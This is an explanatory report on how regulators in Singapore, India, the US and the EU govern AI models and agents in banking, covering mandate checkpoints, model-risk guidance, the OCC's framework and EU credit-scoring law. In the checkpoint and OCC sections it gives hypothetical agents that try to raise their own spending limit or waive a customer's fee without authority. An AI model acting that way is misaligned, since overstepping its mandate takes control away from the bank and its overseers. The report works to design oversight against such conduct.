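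The bank keeps records of the proposal, the data as they stood at that moment, the versions of the agent and the mandate, the result of each check, and the officer's name and reason. Baker McKenzie says such records are for review, accountability and remediation if the outcome is not what the bank intended. In this case, the bank could use them to explain the refusal to the customer. It could also see from them that a six-month-old income check can miss a lost job, and tighten the rule.

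| What the agent tries to do | What the checkpoint does |
|---|---|
| Raise a limit by $1,500 | Lets the change through |
| Raise a limit by $3,000 | Sends it to a credit officer |
| Raise a limit by $6,000 | Blocks it |
| Raise the same customer's limit by $1,500 four times in a year | Lets one through, sends the second and third to an officer because the running total exceeds $2,500, and blocks the fourth |
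| Raise any limit once the month's total has reached $4 million | Blocks it |
| Raise its own monthly total | Blocks it and alerts risk staff |

It matters that these checks come before the action, because a bank that raises a limit by mistake can lower it the next day but cannot take back the $3,000 the customer has already spent.

### When the mandate is out of date

The checkpoint compares each action with the mandate but does not ask whether the mandate is still right. In the example, the monthly total of $4 million comes from the bank's risk appetite. If customers eventually borrow half of the extra credit, 4% of them default and the bank loses 75% of what they owe, the expected loss on a month's increases is

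$$\$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.75 = \$60{,}000$$

Suppose the board will accept an expected loss of at most $60,000. If a recession pushes the default rate up to 6%, the same increases carry an expected loss of $90,000, and the bank would have to cut the monthly total to about $2.7 million to get back within the board's limit. Until it does, the checkpoint will keep approving increases that exceed the board's appetite and recording them all as compliant.

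A mandate would not limit an agent that could change it. A bank could have a separate program lower the total automatically when its measure of risk rises, and require a manager's signature to raise it. This protects the bank's capital, but false alarms would restrict customers' credit needlessly. The cuts could also be unfair to some customers, as happened in the Santander researchers' simulation when all the lending programs became more cautious. The bank would therefore need to check who was losing access to credit whenever the total fell.

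### Agents that belong to customers

The harder problem may come from agents that the bank does not own. In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he explained that a bank receiving an instruction from such an agent does not know whether the customer authorised the agent or whether the agent is following the customer's instructions. Chia also asked who is responsible if the agent goes beyond those instructions, but did not answer.

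He concluded from SAFR's first phase that an agent needs enough autonomy to be useful, but also clear boundaries. Its instructions should state what it may do, within which limits and on what conditions. The more discretion it has, the stronger the controls should be. These lessons are design principles, not measurements of how often a checkpoint stops a wrong action.

The next phase includes a "know your agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. A bank would use it to check who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank would then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel. This would let the bank set narrower limits than if the agent used the customer's password, which gives full access, and the bank could block the agent without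 locking out the customer.

MAS also plans a sandbox (a controlled trial) with the Future of Finance Institute. In one of its two uses, an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments and decide when to move money. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the banks would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

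This arrangement separates the company's approval from the bank's. If the company lets its agent move up to $2 million a day and its bank accepts at most $500,000 per instruction from an agent, a transfer of $400,000 is within both limits. The bank's acceptance means only that the transfer meets the bank's conditions, not that the company needed to move the money. If the transfer leaves the company unable to pay its staff, the fault probably lies in the mandate or the agent, both of which the company chose.

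The day before Chia raised the question of responsibility, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong said that institutions and businesses remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. That principle is clear enough for a company with a finance department, but it does not settle how a bank and a consumer should share a loss when the consumer's agent has misread an instruction.

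### India's draft on model risk

On 24 June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, that treats AI as one kind of model among many. The draft covers 11 types of institution, from commercial banks to credit information companies. It doesn't mention AI agents by name, but its definition of a model is wide enough to include them. A tool counts as a model if its use materially affects decisions, whether or not the institution calls it one. The Reserve Bank's example is a spreadsheet for pricing loans.

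The board approves the framework for managing models and the bank's appetite for model risk. Staff sort the models into tiers, and the board's risk management committee must review the validation report and approve every high-risk model before the bank uses it. Managers can approve the rest under delegated authority. When setting tiers, the bank should not let a low score on one factor, such as complexity, cancel out a high score on another, such as importance. For AI, the bank should also consider the system's autonomy.

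Under India's draft, banks should document the reasons for each approval. They can approve a model with known problems as an exception, but their approval rules should cover deadlines for fixing the problems, and the committee should monitor the model more closely. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the 2012 value-at-risk model relying on a plan to automate it, but did not check that anyone carried out the plan. At an Indian bank that followed the draft, the committee's monitoring should have revealed the delay.

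The draft also deals with approvals that become outdated. Before any change to a model, the bank should assess the effects in writing. The bank decides which changes are material, and after a material change the model must be validated and approved again. If a model updates itself, the bank should set out exactly what may change automatically and justify allowing it. For example, a lender could let a model adjust the weights of its existing variables each month but require approval before it uses a new variable.

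Retired models stay in the inventory for at least ten years. Knight Capital's Power Peg code could still run nine years after the firm stopped using it. A similar list would have reminded programmers in 2012 that the code existed, though it would not have removed it.

For AI models, the draft asks for several safeguards at once:

- people in command, either approving decisions individually or monitoring the system
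- ways to override, suspend or switch off the model, including a kill switch
- regular human review of the model's outputs and decisions

The overseers need enough expertise to challenge the model. The draft lists automation bias, over-reliance and decision fatigue as risks, and says banks should learn from their records of overrides, incidents and near misses. It does not call for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, which banks could do with planted test cases.

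### Responsibility for bought-in models

Under the Indian draft, a bank is accountable for the results of every model it uses, including those from outside suppliers. It should validate a supplier's model itself even if the supplier provides a certificate, and the contract should give it enough technical documentation to do so. Both the bank and its supervisor should have the right to audit. If a supplier will not disclose enough about an AI model, the bank should reduce the risk, for example by limiting the model's use. Under Singapore's guidelines, institutions should similarly consider limiting, suspending or replacing outside AI that carries more risk than they are willing to accept.

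A small co-operative bank will find it hard to get audit rights from a large AI company. The bank may then have to give up the product or use it only for minor tasks. That would be safe, but it could leave small banks further behind large ones.

The draft also calls for the board's risk committee to give every bought-in model enhanced oversight, whatever its tier. If a bank has 80 such models and the committee can spend 12 hours a year on them, each model gets nine minutes, even one that only suggests subject lines for marketing emails. The committee would do better to concentrate on the few that affect lending or capital, but the draft's wording does not clearly allow this.

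The draft makes the institution accountable for its models' results and the board responsible for overseeing the framework. ThePrint reported, less precisely, that the draft places responsibility for AI-driven decisions on the board.

The consultation closed on 24 July 2026, according to DSCI (2026), and no final version had appeared by early September. The final text would still be guidance, and the Reserve Bank's binding Directions would prevail where the two conflict. The Reserve Bank has also said it may issue further requirements for AI models.

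### Approval in advance and approval at the moment of action

The Indian draft concentrates on whether a bank should use a system at all, while SAFR covers whether a running system should take its next step. The credit card agent shows why a bank needs to consider both questions.

Before approving the agent, validators can test it on thousands of past requests to find out whether it misjudges seasonal workers, treats similar customers differently or lends to people who later default. A checkpoint that checks one request at a time will miss most of these problems. For example, it will pass every increase if the agent gradually starts to favour riskier customers whose incomes and payment records still meet the conditions.

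The checkpoint is better at stopping actions that nobody thought to test. Validators might not expect the agent to try to raise its own monthly total, but the checkpoint blocks the attempt because the mandate doesn't allow it. The checkpoint also keeps working after a supplier changes the model behind the agent, which limits the damage while the bank finds out what has changed.

A checkpoint can miss refusals entirely. An agent that turns down a request changes nothing in the customer's account, so it may have no action to submit. An agent that wrongly refused every customer with two jobs could run for years without triggering an alarm, much like Wells Fargo's loan-modification software. The bank would have to treat refusals as actions too, or regularly recheck a sample of refusals.

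A checkpoint is also software that decides which customers get credit, and it can have a wrong limit or a faulty formula. India's definition of a model includes decision-based rules that materially affect decisions, so an Indian bank that adopted Singapore's idea would probably have to validate the checkpoint, enter it in the inventory and have someone with the right authority approve it before using it to decide credit limits.

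## United States: model risk guidance and the bank examiners' AI framework

American regulators narrowed their definition of a model in April 2026, whereas India's draft guidance would treat a spreadsheet for pricing loans as a model. The American guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use these systems, but the framework does not impose any requirements on banks.

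### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model easily fits this definition, but an AI assistant that writes a paragraph about a bakery's accounts does not, because its output is not a quantitative estimate.

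Banks were to have each model validated by people who had neither built nor used it. The validators checked whether the theory behind the model was sound, whether it kept working in use, and whether its predictions matched what later happened. The guidance called the principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They need competence, but also a reason to speak up and enough influence to be heard, which JPMorgan's reviewers lacked in January 2012.

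The board and senior managers were responsible for the bank's overall approach to managing model risk. The board could delegate the work, but it had to make sure that model risk stayed within its tolerance, and it needed reports on the risk from individual models and from all models combined.

SR 11-7 was only guidance, but examiners applied it prescriptively, according to RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. That law lets Congress overturn agencies' rules and defines "rule" broadly enough to include nonbinding guidance, so the finding did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks.

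### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps much of the old structure. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists sections on model development and use, validation and monitoring, governance, and models bought from suppliers. Roval AI, a technology vendor, writes that effective challenge also remains.

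Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but they can make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other controls to compensate, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A business unit that wants a model approved quickly will also claim urgency. A sensible compensating control would be to keep the old model running and apply the stricter of the two models' limits.

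The new definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran in spreadsheets but would still count, because it applied statistical theory. Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool might well not count, if it only applied the relief programmes' rules. A bank that validates only tools that meet this definition could therefore miss an error as serious as Wells Fargo's, unless its ordinary software testing catches it.

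The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. They say a bank's failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism" (examiners formally telling a bank that something is wrong). An examiner who finds an unvalidated mortgage model would need another basis for criticising the bank, such as a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

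The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It still covers a machine-learning model that only estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, doesn't list such a request. The request had probably not appeared by then, but the list skips number 14 and another agency could have published it.

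### A framework written for examiners

The law firm Goodwin read the OCC's May report on banking risks as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming (*OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon*, 2026). On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), together with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI.

The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, so a chatbot that tidies up emails counts, even though the name suggests a machine far cleverer than people. The term comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The OCC (2026) discloses in the framework that it prepared the text with the help of this technology, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

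The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It has 16 components, grouped under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
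| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

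Banks do not have to use the framework, even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most law firms that have written about it still advise banks to read it closely, because it previews the questions examiners may ask. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that it covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC could run the same agent as a national bank, but its examiners would have no equivalent document. Mayer Brown calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to release such a framework.

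### Actions outside an agent's authority

The framework's guidance on purpose is the most relevant to decisions that no manager has approved. Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, who may use it, which data it may reach and when a person must review or suspend it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these boundaries in terms they can test. For example, a bank can test "may read balances and book appointments, and may not waive fees", whereas "helps customers with their accounts" is too vague to test.

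The OCC adds that an action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose an agent with that mandate finds a way to cancel a $35 late fee for a customer who paid late because of a hospital stay. An employee would probably have cancelled it too, and nobody complains. A bank that investigated only bad outcomes would overlook this case, even though the agent gave away money without authority and may next time do so for 10,000 customers.

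A bank also needs to notice when a tool's use expands. In the OCC's example, a tool approved for internal research may need another review before customers see its output or employees base decisions on it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that governance may include formal approval at meaningful stages of a system's life.

According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC does not regard clicking a button as enough when a person must approve an action. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that too many approvals, or too little time to intervene, can undermine oversight. An examiner could test for this by dividing a reviewer's working day by the number of cases approved.

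Some failures also give no technical sign. An agent can be online, respond quickly and report no errors while it sends payments to the wrong people. The framework therefore covers limits on how fast an agent may act, circuit breakers, kill switches, and tested ways to keep operating without the agent and to compensate customers.

Brokers, including those that banks own, also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* says the risks of AI agents include acting without a person's validation and approval and exceeding the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it creates no new duties.

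### Testing systems that keep changing

SR 11-7's approach to validation suited models that gave the same output for the same input. Many generative systems do not, and their behaviour can also change when someone edits a prompt or a supplier updates the model. A single validation may therefore not be enough, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out.

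If an AI customer-service agent gives the wrong interest rate in 2% of its replies to a common question, a tester who asks the question once has a 2% chance of finding the error. Asking it 100 times raises that chance to 87%. The result still applies only to the version the bank tested. The tests may also include deliberate attacks, and a second language model may grade the answers, which makes hundreds of repetitions practical.

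Suppliers complicate this because the bank may not know when to repeat the tests. The framework raises the question of whether a supplier must warn the bank before changing a model, and whether the contract settles who is responsible for the harm an error causes. Some suppliers build their products on another company's model, so a bank can depend on a firm it has no contract with. The bank is still generally accountable for managing the risks. The OCC was also revising its approach to suppliers in general. It proposed guidance in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November.

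### A lending agent and a drafting assistant in the four tiers

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. An agent's classification may also depend on how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters much less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

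For example, suppose a simple agent sends 500 payments a day of $2,000 each. If a faulty rule misdirects all of them, the bank sends $1 million to the wrong accounts in one day. Suppose an advanced model drafts 50 internal memos a day and makes a mistake in five of them. If each mistake takes five minutes to correct, a colleague spends 25 minutes a day fixing them.

The framework illustrates the principle with four tiers. Tier 4, the lowest risk, is for uses that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, is for uses that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, puts instant credit decisions and payment bots that act on their own in Tier 1.

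An agent that approves or refuses small-business loans of up to $50,000 within seconds therefore belongs in Tier 1. It decides alone, a wrongful refusal can harm the applicant, and the bank cannot easily undo a bad loan. An assistant that improves the wording of internal training notes belongs in Tier 4, as long as an employee decides what to use and the notes contain no customer data.

If a credit officer uses the assistant to summarise the bakery's accounts for a loan decision, it no longer belongs in Tier 4. It does not clearly belong in Tier 1 either, because the officer still makes the decision. The OCC sets no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, so the bank has to choose a tier in between and justify its choice.

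The lending agent may also need two kinds of review. If it relies on a conventional credit score, the April guidance applies to the model that produces the score, while the November framework is more relevant to the agent. A sound scoring model could still give the wrong answer if the agent read the bakery's monthly sales as weekly sales and so overstated its income fourfold. Validators who tested only the scoring model would miss that mistake.

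The tiers reflect a view the OCC has held for some time. As acting head of the agency, Michael Hsu compared banks' use of AI with the history of electronic trading, in which software first supplied information, then assisted traders and finally traded by itself. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he said that the danger of weak controls rises steeply from phase to phase, and that banks should establish clear controls between phases.

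### No separate risk appetite for AI

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Banks do not have to add up AI-related risk across the business or define a separate risk appetite for AI, though a board may choose to set one. This approach is looser than Singapore's, under which institutions should have a clear risk appetite for AI.

A sound argument supports the OCC's position. If a lending agent grants loans that borrowers do not repay, the bank suffers a credit loss, which should already count toward its credit loss limits. Recording the loss in an AI category as well would count it twice, and moving it there instead would make the loan book look safer than it is. The board would also have to keep deciding which programs count as AI, even though this does not affect the size of the loss.

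The weakness lies in what several uses have in common. Suppose a bank has three agents: one grants loans, one pays invoices and one answers customers' questions about fees. Each has a 5% chance in a given year of a failure that costs $4 million. The bank counts the risks separately, as credit, operational and compliance risk, and each is within its limit. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three in one year is

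$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or one in 8,000. But if the agents run on the same supplier's model and the only likely cause of failure is a bad update that affects them all, the chance could be as high as one in 20. The bank would then lose $12 million, and no single category's report would have prepared the board for it.

The OCC's framework takes this into account. It includes interdependencies among the factors for classifying a use, and internal reports may cover concentrations, meaning heavy dependence on one supplier or system. A bank could therefore limit how much depends on a single model without setting a risk appetite for AI as a whole. That would address the shared cause directly and avoid arguments about what counts as AI.

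An essay published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that classifying risks too broadly creates blind spots that grow over time. Its example is the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when markets and regulators treated all securities rated AAA, the top rating, as similarly safe, though some were ordinary corporate debt and others were complicated packages of risky mortgage securities. Similarly, a bank that files an agent's unauthorised payment under "operational risk", together with power cuts and clerical errors, could fail to notice how often its agents exceed their authority. It can avoid this by tagging all incidents that involve agents, whatever their category.

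### Whether existing duties are enough

Under President Biden, the OCC had already told banks that existing safety and compliance standards applied to AI even where guidance did not mention the technology, according to Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*. The November framework likewise treats banks' legal obligations as unchanged, so discrimination by a lender's AI agent still counts as discrimination by the lender.

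The industry also had a reasonable complaint about the old guidance, SR 11-7. According to the American Banker article, applying it rigidly to large language models created uncertainty and slowed careful uses of them. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

The article accepts that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but warns that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. The November framework, published after the article, fills part of the gap by giving examiners a list of subjects to raise about agents. Examiners still have no standard to hold a bank to, because the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank does not break any requirement in it merely by letting an agent lend without a written purpose, a named owner or a kill switch.

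Regulators can enforce existing duties once something has gone seriously wrong. The OCC fined Wells Fargo in 2021 without a special rule on software, but by then hundreds of borrowers had lost their homes. Duties that regulators enforce mainly after harm are a poor substitute for a standard that requires a bank to test its software beforehand.

Recent changes in supervision may make early action harder. In August 2026 the OCC revised its policies on enforcement and on "matters requiring attention", the problems that examiners formally tell a bank to correct. The aim is to focus on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. If an agent exceeds its authority several times without causing a loss, that early warning could fall below the threshold,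 depending largely on whether examiners treat the missing control as material in itself or wait for a loss.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a regulator can impose a firm requirement on automated systems without making AI a separate category of risk. The SEC's market access rule does this by requiring brokers to block orders above preset limits. A similar rule for banks could require a block on any loan or payment that exceeds an agent's written authority. Banks could still choose their own models, and examiners could test compliance by instructing the agent to make a payment above its limit.

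## European Union: the AI Act, data protection law and consumer credit law

The European Union has binding rules on automated lending, whereas the OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank could do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act regulates AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and a 2023 directive lets consumers request human review of an automated credit assessment. Lawmakers wrote all three mainly to protect applicants, so any protection for the bank's own capital is largely a side effect.

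### A credit score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

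The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret that article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

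The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), divides Article 22 into three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software profiled people automatically.
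- The effects must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

The court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing one decision between them. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made the decision, and the lender generally could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

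The ruling treats a credit score as a decision only where the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the court set no percentage for this. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off and its credit officers refuse 980 of them. The score probably determines the outcome, although the officers might have refused most of these people anyway after reading their files. If the officers refuse only 600, the bank has a much better case that its staff make the decisions.

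The bank's board should also want to know this figure, because if officers almost always follow an outside score, the bank has in effect delegated lending authority to a company whose model it may never have tested.

### The explanation owed to the customer

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by giving her neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

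According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

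For a simple points system, that is easy to calculate. If an applicant has a score of $s$, the cut-off is $c$ and each unit of some factor adds $w$ points, the change needed in that factor is

$$\Delta x = \frac{c - s}{w}$$

If a scoring system adds 5 points for each year at the same address, an applicant who is 15 points short would have needed three more years there. A machine-learning model may have no fixed weight for each factor, so the company would have to change the applicant's data and run the model again to find what would have changed the result. The answer is most useful if it concerns something the applicant can correct or dispute, such as a wrongly recorded debt.

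Companies can no longer withhold information simply by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. National law cannot deny access in every case where it would reveal a trade secret. Two months later, LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that the explanation must cover which inputs affected a credit score, how they affected it and how much weight each had.

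A bank that buys scores should therefore get the right to this information in its contract with the agency. Without that information, the bank can neither answer a customer properly nor tell whether a refusal came from a real risk or a mistake in the data.

### Article 22 and the proposals to change it

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. A company may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that national laws must provide the same three rights. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on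 scoring was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

The meaning of "necessary" matters to online lenders. A bank can argue that it needs software to give thousands of people a decision within seconds, but a refused applicant can reply that a credit officer could have decided any one of those cases.

In November 2025 the European Commission largely sided with the lenders, proposing in its Digital Omnibus package that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would give banks more certainty about small online loans, but it would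 remove a reason to ask whether a lending decision needs a person.

The proposal has met resistance. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to omit the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft report by two European Parliament committees that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft.

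The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a new text.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

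The AI Act covers a lender's AI even where a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. According to the Act's preamble, these systems affect access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

A credit model is high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and its purpose is to assess natural persons, according to Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025). The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool would probably have fallen outside it. Models that combine traditional statistics with machine learning are harder to classify. Advisense reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), which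 coordinates bank regulation across the EU, wants such systems assessed case by case, based on what they mainly do.

The Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank can block a suspicious payment quickly without meeting all the high-risk duties. The exception can also cover systems that do serious harm. In the United States, for example, Wells Fargo's fraud software led to frozen accounts for more than a million customers. If a European bank's fraud system froze accounts automatically, Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because losing access to a bank account can affect someone as seriously as a refused loan.

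| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person who wants a credit card | Yes | It assesses an individual's creditworthiness |
| Detecting fraudulent card payments | No | The Act has an exception for financial fraud |
| Deciding on a loan to a limited company | Generally no | The entry covers only natural persons |
| Choosing the price and timing of share orders | No | The list does not mention trading |
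| Calculating the bank's required capital | No | The preamble excludes this purpose |

The exclusion for capital calculations is narrow in practice because, under EU capital rules, a bank that uses its own ratings to calculate capital is expected to use them in lending decisions too. A machine-learning model that rates mortgage customers for both purposes would be high-risk because it helps decide who gets a mortgage.

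The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The law firm William Fry expects them to matter particularly to firms that assess creditworthiness with AI (*High-Risk AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. High-risk duties for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

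Systems already in use when the duties begin generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. This spares banks from rebuilding every old model at once, but it also gives them a reason to describe changes as minor or to keep outdated models longer than they should.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns design. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

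- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

These rules do not require a person to approve every loan. A bank could let the system decide alone while staff monitor it, as long as the oversight suits the risks and the GDPR allows the automated decision. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias offers limited protection, since a warning did not stop participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from following discriminatory advice.

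Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a scoring model must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or support decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

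A bank that builds a model for itself is both provider and deployer, so it must meet both sets of duties. Article 27 also requires banks to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Violating provider or deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How the duties fit with banking law

Banks can meet some of these duties through controls they already have. A bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance automatically satisfies Article 26's duty to monitor the system. It can keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. A bank that builds its own model can also rely on its existing governance for most of the quality management system the Act requires of providers.

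The EBA began comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law in January 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). It focused on creditworthiness and credit scoring. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the two and saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

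The AI Act and banking law do not contradict each other, but a bank that complies with one does not necessarily comply with the other. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, the EBA pointed out that the AI Act offers no simplified way to comply with its rules on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even though banking law already has extensive requirements on these subjects. For example, a bank whose risk staff review a sample of its credit ratings each quarter can use that work as evidence of oversight, but it must also show that someone can understand, override and stop the scoring system while it is running.

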